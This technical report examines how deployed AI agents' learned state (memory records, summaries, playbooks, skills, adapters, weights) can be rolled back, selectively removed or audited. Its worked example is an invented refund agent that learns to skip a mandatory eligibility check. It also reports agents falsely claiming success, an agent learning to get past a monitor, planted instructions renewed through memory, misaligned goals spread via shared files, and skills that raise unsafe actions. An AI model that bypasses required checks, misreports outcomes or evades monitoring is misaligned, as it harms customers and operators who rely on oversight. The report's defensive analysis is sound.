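# Reversing what deployed AI agents have learned: memory, playbooks, distilled experience and reinforcement-learning updates

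## What a deployed agent learns and where it is stored

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, with software around it that supplies the model's input and keeps information between steps. A growing number of agents change with use after release. Such an agent saves facts, notes on past tasks, strategies and small programs, and draws on them in later work. Within a few weeks it can handle the same request differently, although nobody has edited its instructions. In this report, *learned state* means everything that changes an agent's later behaviour because of earlier use. Reversing it means undoing the effect of some experience, preferably without losing the rest of what the agent learned. How hard that is depends mostly on where the lesson is stored.

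A language model has a large set of numerical parameters, called weights, and a context, which is the text it works from at a given moment. While the weights stay fixed, the model itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that appeared by January 2026, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep old memories but cannot form new ones and rely on notebooks. Software can keep similar notes for a model. Chat products condense past conversations into a user profile and insert it at the start of the next one, and coding agents load a file of project notes. Because agents also write to these stores, their behaviour can change considerably without any change to the weights. Some companies also train the weights on live use. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, does this with its own model.

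### The layers of learned state

The most short-lived layer is the session context, which consists of the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, and any plan the agent has formed but not yet carried out. The layer below it is the KV cache, which stores numbers called keys and values. A language model computes these for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them again when it processes later tokens, so storing them saves the server from recomputing them.

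Closing the session deletes both. Removing one item while the session continues is harder, because anything the model produced after reading the item may reflect it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a running agent as a chain of states, R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t), where each state depends on the previous state and one new observation. If an unwanted item arrives at step τ, every state before τ is unaffected, and software can keep that part of the cache and delete the rest. Nothing from τ onwards is safe to keep unless somebody can trace the item's influence token by token.

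A *memory record* is a stored item, such as a fact or an account of a past task, that software later puts back into the agent's context. Deleting one usually takes a single command, but Yao and colleagues found that deletion made no difference to a session that had already read the record, because that session's summaries and plans still contained the information.

Summaries are the simplest *derived items*, meaning items that an agent or its software made from earlier ones. Software produces them when a context grows too long (compaction) or to condense a month of chats into a profile. A summary restates its sources in new words, so a search for the original wording can miss it. It also tends to draw on many sources, so deleting it removes good information along with the bad. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) handles shared items by counting references. Its software follows the links from a deleted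 memory to the summaries and reflections built on it, and separates those that depend only on that memory from those that have other sources.

Playbooks and skills are one step further removed from the original experience. A *playbook* is a growing list of written strategies and warnings that the agent reads before it acts. A *skill* is a reusable procedure, written or executable, that the agent can call up for a kind of task. *Experience distillation* is the general term for turning records of past tasks into such lessons, or into training data. Playbooks and skills are still text or code, so a person can read them. But a general rule rarely shows where it came from, and an executable skill keeps working even if the record behind it no longer exists. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) treats this as a failure of the store itself, in which summaries, cached outputs and several kinds of skill can stay visible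 to the agent after their source is gone.

The last two layers hold numbers rather than text. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. In principle, an operator can unload it and get the original model back. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests training skills into removable adapters for this reason, but says it is unclear how well this would work. An operator can't remove one bad lesson without unloading the whole adapter, because all its lessons are mixed together in the same weights.

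The same is true of the model's weights, on a larger scale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Researchers have approximate methods for making a model unlearn training data, but Yao and colleagues call the results notoriously hard to verify.

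*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay of 13 June 2026, draws two distinctions that help explain why the layers fall in roughly this order. Updates can be legible or inscrutable, and bounded or unbounded. If they are unbounded, the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. An operator can see what an agent has retained as legible text and remove it when behaviour goes wrong, but can do neither with inscrutable changes to weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and a memory bank of ten thousand notes is legible only in theory if nobody reads it.

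### Agentic Context Engineering

In a playbook, a single experience becomes a standing rule. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACE that builds a playbook by giving a language model three roles, without changing its weights.

1. The generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context. This leaves a record of reasoning, actions and results, and the generator also marks which playbook entries helped and which misled it.
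2. The reflector goes through that record, together with whatever feedback exists, and draws out lessons. The feedback may be a correct answer, or only the fact that a piece of code ran or crashed. The reflector can refine its lessons over several rounds.
3. The curator turns the lessons into short new entries. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, then merges them into the playbook.

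Each entry holds one small unit, such as a strategy, a concept or a common mistake, along with an identifier and two counters for how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful. New entries go at the end of the list. Existing entries stay in place while their counters change, and a separate step removes near-duplicates by comparing the entries' meanings.

A system can instead have the model rewrite the whole text after every task, but Zhang and colleagues show how that can fail. In their example, an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet worked through AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email and a file system. At step 60, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model reached with no notes.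 This is called *context collapse*. A comparison within ACE suggests that adding entries works better than rewriting. On AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks, the agent completed 76.2% when the system added entries to the playbook and 67.3% when it rewrote the playbook.

ACE raised the average score of an agent built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 across both difficulty levels of AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reflector had the correct answers, and to 57.2% when it did not. With correct answers available, it raised the average on two financial benchmarks from 69.1% to 81.9%. All three roles ran on the same model, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger teacher.

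The results depend heavily on feedback. In one of the financial tests, which asks for labels on terms in company filings, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned on the job without correct answers. On the same task, Zhang and colleagues also instructed the reflector to insert harmful lessons. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when it did this at every step, but was 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, close to the 78.3% of the clean run. They read this as robustness, which is true of average accuracy. But an average can hide a bad rule that applies only to one kind of request, and that is usually the problem when someone wants a lesson undone.

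Learning is easier to reverse when it is stored as a list of separate entries than as a rewritten page, because an operator can delete one entry without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues point out that readable contexts make selective unlearning possible, but they suggest it as future work and do not test it. Each entry in the format they describe has an identifier and counters, but they do not mention a link to the tasks it came from.

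### A refund agent that learns the wrong lesson

In an invented example, an online shop deploys a customer-service agent. Company policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the agent must call an eligibility tool before it pays a refund. Customers rate each chat from one to five stars, and the learning software treats a high rating as success.

The eligibility tool times out while the agent is handling a refund request from an angry customer whose kettle arrived 50 days earlier. The agent pays the refund without the check, and the customer gives five stars. Two similar chats follow that week, and in one of them the customer is eligible. The lesson from these chats then moves through the agent's memory store.

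- **Chat record.** The software saves all three chats with their tool calls and ratings. Anyone who opens them can see that the eligibility call is missing.
- **Summary.** A nightly job condenses the week: "Customers who received a refund in the first reply gave five stars. Customers who waited for checks gave three." Both sentences are true. The missing call has dropped out of sight.
- **Playbook entry.** The reflector and curator produce a rule: "For complaints about faulty goods, offer the refund in the first reply and do not delay the customer with checks." Every further five-star chat adds one to its helpful counter.
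- **Skill.** After some weeks the agent packages the routine as a small program, quick_refund, which looks up the order, sends the payment and writes an apology. It has no eligibility step.

Nobody attacked this agent, and the feedback was accurate, since the customers were pleased. But a rating measures satisfaction, not eligibility.

Suppose the company discovers the first chat and deletes it. The summary, the entry and the skill all remain, and the agent keeps paying refunds. Deleting the entry as well still leaves the skill. Each new refund has also produced another well-rated chat, so even if the company deleted the original three chats, the agent would soon learn the same rule from the later ones. The chat with the eligible customer also supports a lesson worth keeping, which is that customers like a fast first answer. If the company had instead trained an adapter or the model's weights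 with star ratings as the reward, the agent would have the same habit, but there would be no text for an operator to delete.

### Safety training no longer comes last

Until recently, developers built language models in a fairly fixed order. They trained a model on a very large body of text, trained it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, tested it, froze the weights and released it. Because safety training came at or near the end, it could correct what the model had learned earlier, and no later training could weaken it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning in deployment removes it. The final stage of learning now happens while the agent works, under the incentives its tasks create and from examples that no developer chose with safety in mind.

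The essay concludes that tests before release become less informative, because testers cannot easily construct the chains of cause and effect that build up in an agent's memory over months of real use. It also concludes that keeping dangerous material out of the original training data protects less if the agent can pick the material up later, and that an agent that learns from a monitor's verdicts is in effect training to get past the monitor.

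This concern predates the phrase. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (October 2025) observed that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static base model. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights update on user satisfaction. Most users who push back against a refusal are legitimate, so over thousands of exchanges the assistant refuses less and less, until the original safety report no longer describes the model in use. The refund agent goes wrong in much the same way.

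It is unclear how much of this applies when the weights stay frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval because an operator can delete the text. That seems too quick, because testing the refund agent with an empty memory means testing a different system from the one that serves customers in its third month, and there is some evidence that accumulated memory can weaken safety behaviour by itself. The June essay counts text memories among the risks but expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will suffice where updates are text-based and bounded.

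Sceptics can reply that useful continual learning in language models is still limited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conceded as much in January 2026, when it judged learning at scale in frontier models to be some way off. Measurements from later in the year mostly bear this out for agents that learn through context and memory. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, published in June, ran agents through sequences of related problems, such as forty questions about one unfamiliar database, and compared each agent with a copy of itself that kept no history. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent captured:

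gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context and no memory system, captured 25.4%. ACE came tenth with 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per full run. The tasks and models differ from those in the original ACE paper, so both sets of results can be right, but the 17-point gain from a playbook on AppWorld evidently does not carry over to every setting.

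*ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026) also found that plain context did about as well on average as explicitly maintaining skills. Weaker models built large, fragmented collections of skills and rarely used them. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) gives agents tasks made up of five professional assignments, or levels, with later levels building on earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. These pass rates reflect both the difficulty of the work and the quality of the learning, so they support the sceptics less directly than the June figures do.

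The reply is a strong argument against forecasts that agents will soon remake themselves on the job, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about bad lessons. An agent that learns poorly can still learn a harmful lesson as crude as the refund rule. Asawa and colleagues also report that agents often overfit to what they have just seen and hold on to early beliefs after feedback has shown them to be wrong. When a memory system adds little, though, an operator can wipe it without losing much.

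### Rollback, selective removal, replay and override

*Rollback* restores a whole earlier state and discards everything learned since. It needs a saved copy of that state, either a *snapshot* of the memory or a *checkpoint* of the model's weights. With the relevant copy, it can undo learning in any layer. At the shop, rollback to the day before the kettle chat would remove the refund rule along with everything useful the agent had learned since, such as a courier's new tracking format.

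*Selective removal* takes out one source and what the agent derived from it, and keeps the rest. It works best on text. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they discovered. Most of them found that throwing a rock hard enough breaks it into extra building blocks. The experimenters erased every mention of this trick from one agent's memory files, then ran the edited and intact versions five times on each of four goals. The edited agent built an average of two towers, as many as the starting supply of blocks allows, while the intact one built six. The edited agent's scores on the other three goals did not change. This is encouraging, but the trick was distinctive and the experimenters knew what to look for. The refund rule would probably be harder to remove because it appears in four places in four different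 wordings, one of which is code.

*Replay* reruns recorded steps without the removed item to rebuild whatever depended on it. For the refund agent, this would mean running the learning software again on the week's chats, without the two improper refunds, to see what summary and rule it produces. Yao and colleagues prove that replay can restore a running agent to the exact state it would have been in had it never encountered the item. The proof assumes that the model's output is repeatable and that the agent has taken no irreversible action in the outside world since encountering it. The second assumption fails at the shop because the money has already been paid out.

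*Override* blocks the learned behaviour with an instruction or an outside check but leaves the learned item in place. The shop could add a line to the agent's instructions, or change the payment tool to reject any refund without a positive eligibility result. Override applies to all layers because it acts on behaviour, wherever the lesson is stored. Because the lesson is still there, it can resurface. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an instruction to forget seemed to work when tested with a single simple question, but more varied questions brought the information out again.

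The other three operations differ from layer to layer.

| Layer | Rollback | Selective removal | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context and KV cache | End the session or cut back to an earlier point | Only through replay of what followed | Yes, from the step where the item entered |
| Memory records | Restore a snapshot | Delete the record | For later records that the item influenced |
| Summaries | Restore a snapshot | Delete, or rewrite from the remaining sources | Yes, if the sources survive |
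| Playbooks and skills | Restore a snapshot | Delete the entry or skill, once someone has traced it | Yes, if the task records survive |
| Adapters | Unload, or load an earlier version | Only the whole adapter | Retrain without the source |
| Weights | Restore a checkpoint | No reliable method | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the source |

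## Versioning an agent's memory and restoring an earlier version

Rollback is the simplest way to reverse learning because nobody has to work out what a bad lesson influenced. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a whole snapshot does not require a record of which entries came from which others. But somebody must have saved the earlier state, and a lot of memory software keeps only the current one, so the old wording is lost when the software overwrites or merges an entry.

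### What to record in advance

An append-only event log records each change to an agent's memory as a new entry and never deletes entries. Software can restore the memory as it stood at any point by starting with an empty memory and applying the entries in order up to that point. This requires each entry to contain the text the agent wrote to memory. If an entry contains only the conversation that led to the write, the language model has to condense that conversation again and may produce different text.

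Snapshots avoid the rebuilding but take up more space. If each of 100 writes adds one record and the agent deletes nothing, snapshots taken after every write hold 5,050 records in total, while the log has 100 entries. Databases often combine the two methods by taking snapshots at intervals and applying the log from the nearest one.

The operator then has to find the right version. People who report a fault usually know what the agent did but not when it learned to do it, so timestamps alone are little help. Labels for the session, the source of the information and the kind of change narrow the search.

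The record should also include the model and the version of the instructions in force at the time. A playbook that worked well with one model may have a different effect on its successor. If a company restores March's memory under a model it adopted in June, the combination is untested. Caches also complicate a restore. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment, R²ECAP, in which reusing cached state could lead to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cache carried traces of the context in which the system had built it. They want audits of reused state to identify both the inputs behind it and the model that reads it. Emptying the caches at every restore would avoid the problem, but the system would then have to recompute them.

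### How ChronoMem works

In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe a version-control system for agent memory, similar to the tools programmers use to track changes in code. They built it into Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK).

1. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem appends the change to an event log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new numbered version. This is a *commit*. It happens in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect, so a crash should not leave half a version behind.
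2. A pointer called HEAD marks the active version. After a normal write, it moves to the newest one.
3. ChronoMem stores a short description of each change. It lists the facts that the write added, altered or removed, summarises them, and gives the type of update, the session and the time.
4. A user can ask for a rollback in plain language, such as "undo what you learned about refunds without checks". ChronoMem searches the descriptions for the version that fits.
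5. It loads that version's snapshot, moves HEAD to it and deletes all later versions.

The fourth step combines two searches, one for matching words and one for similar meaning. Each search ranks the versions, and ChronoMem merges the rankings with a standard formula, in which the constant is usually 60:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A version that comes third in both searches scores 0.0317 and ranks above one that comes first in one search and fortieth in the other, which scores 0.0264. A separate relevance model, the reranker, can then reorder the highest-scoring candidates. Because the searches cover only the descriptions, the computation they need depends on the number of versions, not the size of the memory.

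After a restore, every read from memory must behave as if only the restored version existed. The software between the agent and its store enforces this, so the agent does not have to ignore discarded records itself. However, ChronoMem updates any external search index only after the restore, on a best-effort basis, and a failed update could leave discarded records searchable. The rule also covers only reads from the store. A session that read the bad lesson before the restore still has it in its context, as in the deletion tests by Yao and colleagues, so the operator should also end open sessions.

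### Tests of ChronoMem

Su and colleagues adapted two benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information piece by piece, with frequent updates. The agent first took in the complete history, then received a plain-language request to go back. After the restore, it answered questions or wrote a summary as if the later material had never arrived.

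ChronoMem was weakest at choosing which version to restore. On LoCoMo, its first choice was correct in 20.5% of cases, and the correct version was among its top five in 38.9%. Word search alone chose correctly in 9.3% of cases, and the two searches without the reranker in 12.0%. On MemoryAgentBench, the paper's results table gives 33.4% for the first choice and 60.2% for the top five, but its text gives 39.4% and 65.2%. The two searches without the reranker reached 24.3% and 53.8%.

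These requests were also easier than real ones in one respect, because the experimenters discarded any that did not point to a unique moment. Even so, on LoCoMo the chosen version was within two steps of the correct one in only 31.2% of cases. A rollback deletes all later versions, so a wrong choice can do real damage. ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number, and before an important rollback an operator should look up that number and export a copy of the current memory.

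The tests of behaviour after the restore look better. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three small open models Su and colleagues used. They compared ChronoMem with an instruction to act as if the memory had been rolled back, the same instruction plus the entire history in the prompt, and an ordinary search for relevant memories.

| Method | LoCoMo questions (F1, %) | MemoryAgentBench questions (accuracy, %) | LoCoMo summaries (ROUGE-1, 0 to 1) | MemoryAgentBench summaries (F1, %) |
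|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Instruction with full history | 19.3 | 21.3 | 0.17 | 8.0 |
| Search only | 28.9 | 35.5 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 | 0.25 | 13.0 |

F1 and ROUGE-1 measure how closely an answer or summary matches a reference text. ChronoMem also scored highest on all four tests with the other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, although its lead on LoCoMo summaries was only 0.02 to 0.04 points.

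An agent can answer well from the wrong version, probably in large part because neighbouring versions often contain the same facts. This overlap also limits what the scores prove. On LoCoMo, the correct restore point depends on where the evidence for the answer appears, so the full history usually contains the answer too. A higher score may therefore partly reflect a smaller, less cluttered memory. A direct test would count answers that contain facts from after the restore point. Su and colleagues include this check in their method but publish no rate for it. They also give no results for runs that started from the correct version, so the effect of choosing the wrong one remains unclear.

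### What products restore

Current products offer narrower tools. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describe version histories for individual records in a long-term store. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes the rewind function in ADK, and OpenAI's *Sessions* covers conversation history in its Agents SDK, a similar toolkit.

| Feature | What it restores | What it leaves unrestored |
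|---|---|---|
| Google Memory Bank revisions | One memory record, by revision number | All other records, including any that drew on the same chat |
| Anthropic memory versions | One memory file, when someone writes the old text back | All other files in the store |
| ADK session rewind | The state and files of one session | State and files that belong to the user or the whole app, and outside systems |
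| OpenAI Agents SDK sessions | The conversation history of one session | Long-term memory kept elsewhere, files and outside systems |

Memory Bank, which Google Cloud previously offered as part of its Vertex AI Agent Engine, saves an unchangeable revision whenever a record changes. Developers can label revisions with the source of the information and search by label. Each automatic revision also contains the facts that the software extracted from the source before merging them with the existing record, which helps an investigator see where a wrong statement came from. Google's rollback command restores one record at a time, so if a bad chat altered ten records, somebody has to find and restore all ten.

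Revisions expire after 365 days by default, and developers can turn them off. After a record is deleted, its revisions remain available for at most 48 hours. Memory Bank can also delete records automatically when new information appears to invalidate them, so a correct record deleted by mistake on a Friday evening may be unrecoverable by Monday.

Anthropic keeps versions of an agent's memory for 30 days, and keeps the recent versions of a live record for longer. Each write by an agent is labeled with the session that made it. There is no restore command, so a developer fetches the old text and saves it as a new version. Anthropic also offers a "dreaming" process that consolidates scattered notes into a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. If the consolidated version is worse, the developer can go back to the original, as long as nobody has deleted it.

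The rewind in Google's ADK undoes a chosen request and all later ones in the same session. Those requests stay in the log for auditing but are left out of the model's later input. The rewind is not a single transaction, and Google advises against using it on an active session. It would not remove the refund rule from the shop's playbook in the previous section, because that playbook serves all customers and does not belong to any one session.

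OpenAI's SDK can remove the latest item from a conversation, clear the conversation, or start a branch from an earlier turn. OpenAI's JavaScript documentation suggests that developers use these functions to build their own undo button. The instructions for OpenAI's newer Agents API explain how to list, retrieve and delete sessions, but not how to rewind them. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes another partial restore, which covers files that an agent changed through three specific editing tools.

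Unlike ChronoMem, none of these features restores the whole long-term memory with one command. A developer could write a script that returns every record to the revision it had at a given time, provided those revisions still exist.

Research has not gone much further. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents with persistent state by the operations each one covers. It found retrieval in 269 and writing in 200, but only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call the counts scoping estimates rather than a census, but they aimed most of their search rounds at topics such as rollback and deletion, so they seem unlikely to have missed a large literature. ChronoMem's tests partly fill the gap, but they rolled back ordinary conversation rather than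 a harmful lesson, and Su and colleagues publish no figures for storage or speed.

### Restoring the refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent has made 100 writes to its memory, and write 61 added the playbook rule to pay refunds without checks. The shop notices before the agent turns the rule into a skill. Restoring version 60 removes the bad rule, but it also removes the 39 sound writes that followed, including a courier's new tracking format, a list of products the manufacturer has recalled, and a correction to the holiday opening hours.

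If the shop exported version 100 before the restore, an employee can read the 39 writes and put them back by hand. This might take an hour, but it would not be feasible with 3,900 writes. The employee also has to watch for entries that the bad rule shaped. For example, a later note that "eligibility checks are rarely needed for kitchen appliances" might look like an independent observation, but it reflects three weeks of skipped checks.

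Deleting only the rule would save all 39, and Google's and Anthropic's per-record histories support this, but the shop would need to be confident that nothing else in memory depends on the rule. Without that confidence, it has to choose between rolling back, which loses sound lessons, and deleting only the rule, which may leave bad ones. Rollback makes more sense when the fault is recent or the agent has learned little of value since. The later section on removing one source and everything derived from it covers provenance graphs, which could identify what depends on the rule, and measurements of the overhead of rollback compared with replay.

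### Actions already taken

Restoring the agent's memory to version 60 does not recover the money. Su and colleagues exclude effects outside the agent from ChronoMem's scope, and Google leaves it to developers to restore any external system that an agent's tools have changed. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring internal memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a committed effect such as a payment. Their count of 27 combines all three, and they consider undoing committed effects rarer still.

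With a good log, the shop can at least identify the damage. Ding and colleagues propose linking every action to the records that justified it. The shop could then list the refunds that relied on write 61 and decide whether to reclaim the money or accept the loss. Without such links, it would have to review every refund since that write.

A restore can also create new errors, because it removes the agent's notes on real events. Suppose write 75 recorded that a customer had already received a refund for a broken toaster. After a restore to version 60, the agent has no record of the refund and may pay it a second time if the customer gets in touch again. Operators should therefore keep records of payments, promises and open orders outside the memory they roll back, preferably in the payment system, where the agent can look them up before it acts.

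### Learning the same lesson again

Restoring version 60 removes the rule but may leave the experience behind it in memory. Suppose the three chats entered memory at writes 52, 55 and 58, and the weekly summary at write 59. All four remain after the restore, and the learning software may well produce the same rule the next time it goes through them. To remove the sources too, the shop has to restore version 51, which discards 49 writes. Five of these are the rule and its four sources, so the number of sound writes lost rises from 39 to 44.

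Even then, the conditions that produced the lesson have not changed. Customers still give five stars for quick refunds, and the eligibility tool may time out again. The restore only delays the problem unless the shop repairs the tool and stops treating a high rating as proof of success, or blocks unchecked payments until it has done both.

Lin and colleagues describe several ways stored content can renew itself. In simulations by Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, agents repeated or took for granted personal details from a user's profile, and the user's replies then reinforced the profile. In another study, Zombie Agents, later memory updates renewed instructions that an attacker had planted. Das and colleagues gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions, and some agents passed the goals on through shared files when the experimenters disabled the memory interface. Restoring the memory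 store would not change those files. Lin and colleagues propose following a repaired agent through later updates to see whether the fault returns, which a test on the day of the restore cannot show.

### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Version histories are useful because they keep old information, but this is a problem when the operator has to delete some of it. Suppose a customer's home address entered memory at write 40, and the agent deleted it at her request at write 80. The live memory no longer contains the address, but the 40 snapshots from version 40 to version 79 still do, and so does the log. If the operator restores version 60, the agent can read the address again.

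Lin and colleagues deal with this in their definition of a proper rollback:

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

Here M_t is the memory at the present time t, t₀ is the chosen restore point, and L is the part of memory the agent can read. P_t applies all deletions and access restrictions in force today. The restored memory should therefore equal the old one minus everything the operator has since had to delete or restrict. If an employee lost access to a file at write 70, going back to version 60 must not restore that access. ChronoMem's published restore procedure loads the old snapshot without such a filter, so an operator would have to add one. The list of deletions must also be stored outside the memory, or the rollback would erase it.

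This protects the live memory, but the old copies remain. Lin and colleagues hold that deletion duties also cover retained logs and snapshots, and that a record of what came from what does not need to preserve the deleted text. Anthropic offers a command that works this way, removing the content from an old version but keeping the entry that shows who changed what and when. The command does not work on the current version of a live record, so the developer must first replace or delete that record. Google's 48-hour limit is blunter because it soon ends access to the history of anything a user deletes, whatever the reason.

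Encryption is another option. In LinEra, a system described by Lin and colleagues, deleting a source makes the protected contents of everything recorded as derived from it unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys. How many derived memories are lost depends on how the agent writes them. Deleting 1% of conversation turns destroyed 73.0% of derived memories when the agent summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

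All of these methods make the log less useful for recovery, because the deleted text can't be restored. Keeping customer data and general lessons in separate stores reduces this conflict between deletion and recovery. Anthropic already recommends separate stores where parts of memory have different owners or access rules. The shop could then delete a customer's history on request and still keep every version of its refund playbook, as long as the playbook contains no personal details.

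## Auditing distilled experience before the agent uses it

A restored agent can learn the same bad lesson again, so an operator also needs a way to block the lesson before it enters memory. Checking it then takes less work than repairing the agent later, because the agent has not yet acted on the lesson or built anything from it. Many systems that learn skills include such a check. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists four kinds: automated tests in an isolated environment, review of the draft by a second language model, translation of the skill into formal rules that a program can verify, and approval by a person. Automated tests suit code, but lessons in plain language are usually checked by having another model read them, which can miss a lot.

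### What an auditor has to ask

An auditor who sees the shop's refund rule before it takes effect should ask whether the evidence supports it. The three chats show that customers like quick refunds, but not that the shop can skip checks.

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service that makes distilled experience easier to audit. The service turns records of an agent's tasks into skills and cites recorded events as evidence for the fields of each skill. When a language model summarises a task, ordinary program code deletes any claim it cannot match to an event. The service also counts a failed attempt and its retries as one case, so five tries at one task do not count as five separate successes.

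The auditor also needs to know when the lesson applies. In the kettle chat, the eligibility tool had timed out, so the chat could at most teach the agent something about what to do when the tool is down. But the rule covers every complaint about faulty goods. Zep's format has separate fields for when to use a skill, when not to use it, its preconditions and when to stop. Any of these can be empty if the records contain nothing relevant. An auditor should take an empty "when not to use" field to mean that the skill's limits are unknown, not that it has none.

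The source of the verdict on an outcome also matters, since an agent can report success on a task it failed. Zep grades each outcome as unverified, self-reported or independently verified, based on the identity of whoever submits the result. The grade confirms where a verdict came from, but not that it is true. An operator can import scores from a monitoring platform, choose which score counts as success and register the import as an independent verifier. If the shop did this with its star ratings, the outcomes supporting the refund rule would be graded as independently verified. The task records also deserve some suspicion because they contain text from customers and outside tools, which an attacker may have written.

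Finally, the auditor has to check how the lesson changes the agent's behaviour on requests it was not written for. Evidence from past tasks can't establish this. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests whether a skill written from an earlier success is unsafe on a later task. Chalef and colleagues note that their service does not execute candidate skills, so a skill can have a citation for every step before anyone has seen how an agent behaves when using it.

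### Harmless skills and unsafe actions

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured how skills affect agents' behavior on requests the skills were not written for. They call a skill benign if it describes a procedure for a legitimate purpose and contains no harmful goal or deliberately unsafe instruction. One of their examples explains how to prepare a promotional image: download the picture, edit it, post it to a social media account and confirm that the post went through. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in this skill, but the same steps would help somebody publish a humiliating fake picture of a colleague.

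These skills had already been through a fairly careful audit. Software selected only successful, benign runs without errors or unsafe labels, and replaced details such as file names with placeholders. A language model wrote each skill from this redacted record, and a second pass checked the draft against it. None of the skills were built from harmful requests.

The experimenters ran each request twice, once with no skills and once with the three skills that best matched the request. The model, system prompt, tools, permissions and starting conditions were the same in both runs. They tested five models (Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano) on three benchmarks, each of which pairs benign requests with related harmful ones. They measured accuracy on the benign requests and two rates on the harmful ones: the *unsafe action rate*, which is the share of runs in which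 the agent carries out at least one action that breaks the safety rules, and the share of runs in which it completes the harmful task.

The table gives the average change across the five models, in percentage points, when the agents had skills.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Request pairs | Accuracy | Unsafe action rate | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Household jobs for a simulated robot | 150 | +7.4 | +15.7 | +12.0 |
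| AgentHarm | Jobs that need several online tools | 101 | +10.8 | +6.1 | +2.4 |
| LPS-Bench | Long tasks on a computer | 65 | +12.7 | +9.0 | +4.0 |
| Average | | | +10.3 | +10.3 | +6.1 |

Accuracy and the unsafe action rate both rose by 10.3 points on average, and the unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Skills that experts wrote without using any agent runs raised the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points, so poor distillation by the model is not the only cause.

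Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. These counts exactly match the results for Qwen3-30B, so they appear to cover only that model. Some of the changes could be due to chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same request, but only 11 of the 165 runs that were unsafe without skills became safe with them. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent did not complete the harmful task, so a test that counts only completed harm would have missed them.

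Skills probably increase harm partly because they make an agent more capable at everything, including harmful tasks. But greater capability doesn't explain all of the evidence. In one example, an agent without skills recognised that microwaving a mobile phone is dangerous and refused. With skills, it recognised the danger and turned the microwave on anyway. Zhang and colleagues do not separate refusals from failed attempts among the 151 safe runs, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from greater competence and how much from greater willingness.

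Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions only when they were relevant to the request. Averaged across the 15 combinations, the rate was 43.1% without skills, 43.4% with skills drawn at random from the same collection, and 53.4% with matched skills. Unrelated descriptive text of the same length gave 39.1%, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. An auditor who tests a new skill on randomly chosen harmful requests may therefore see no effect. Requests close to the skill's intended task are the most likely to reveal a problem.

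Distillation also seems to increase the risk. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B by replacing each retrieved skill with the record it came from. The unsafe action rate was higher with the distilled skills than with the records, by 16.0 points on SafeAgentBench, 5.9 on AgentHarm and 6.2 on LPS-Bench. Removing the numbered steps from the skills but keeping their descriptions lowered the rate by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 points. An agent may be readier to follow a skill, which is written as an instruction, than a record of what somebody once did, but this is a guess because distillation also changes the length, structure and wording. The comparison has no accuracy figures either, so the records may have been less useful as well as safer.

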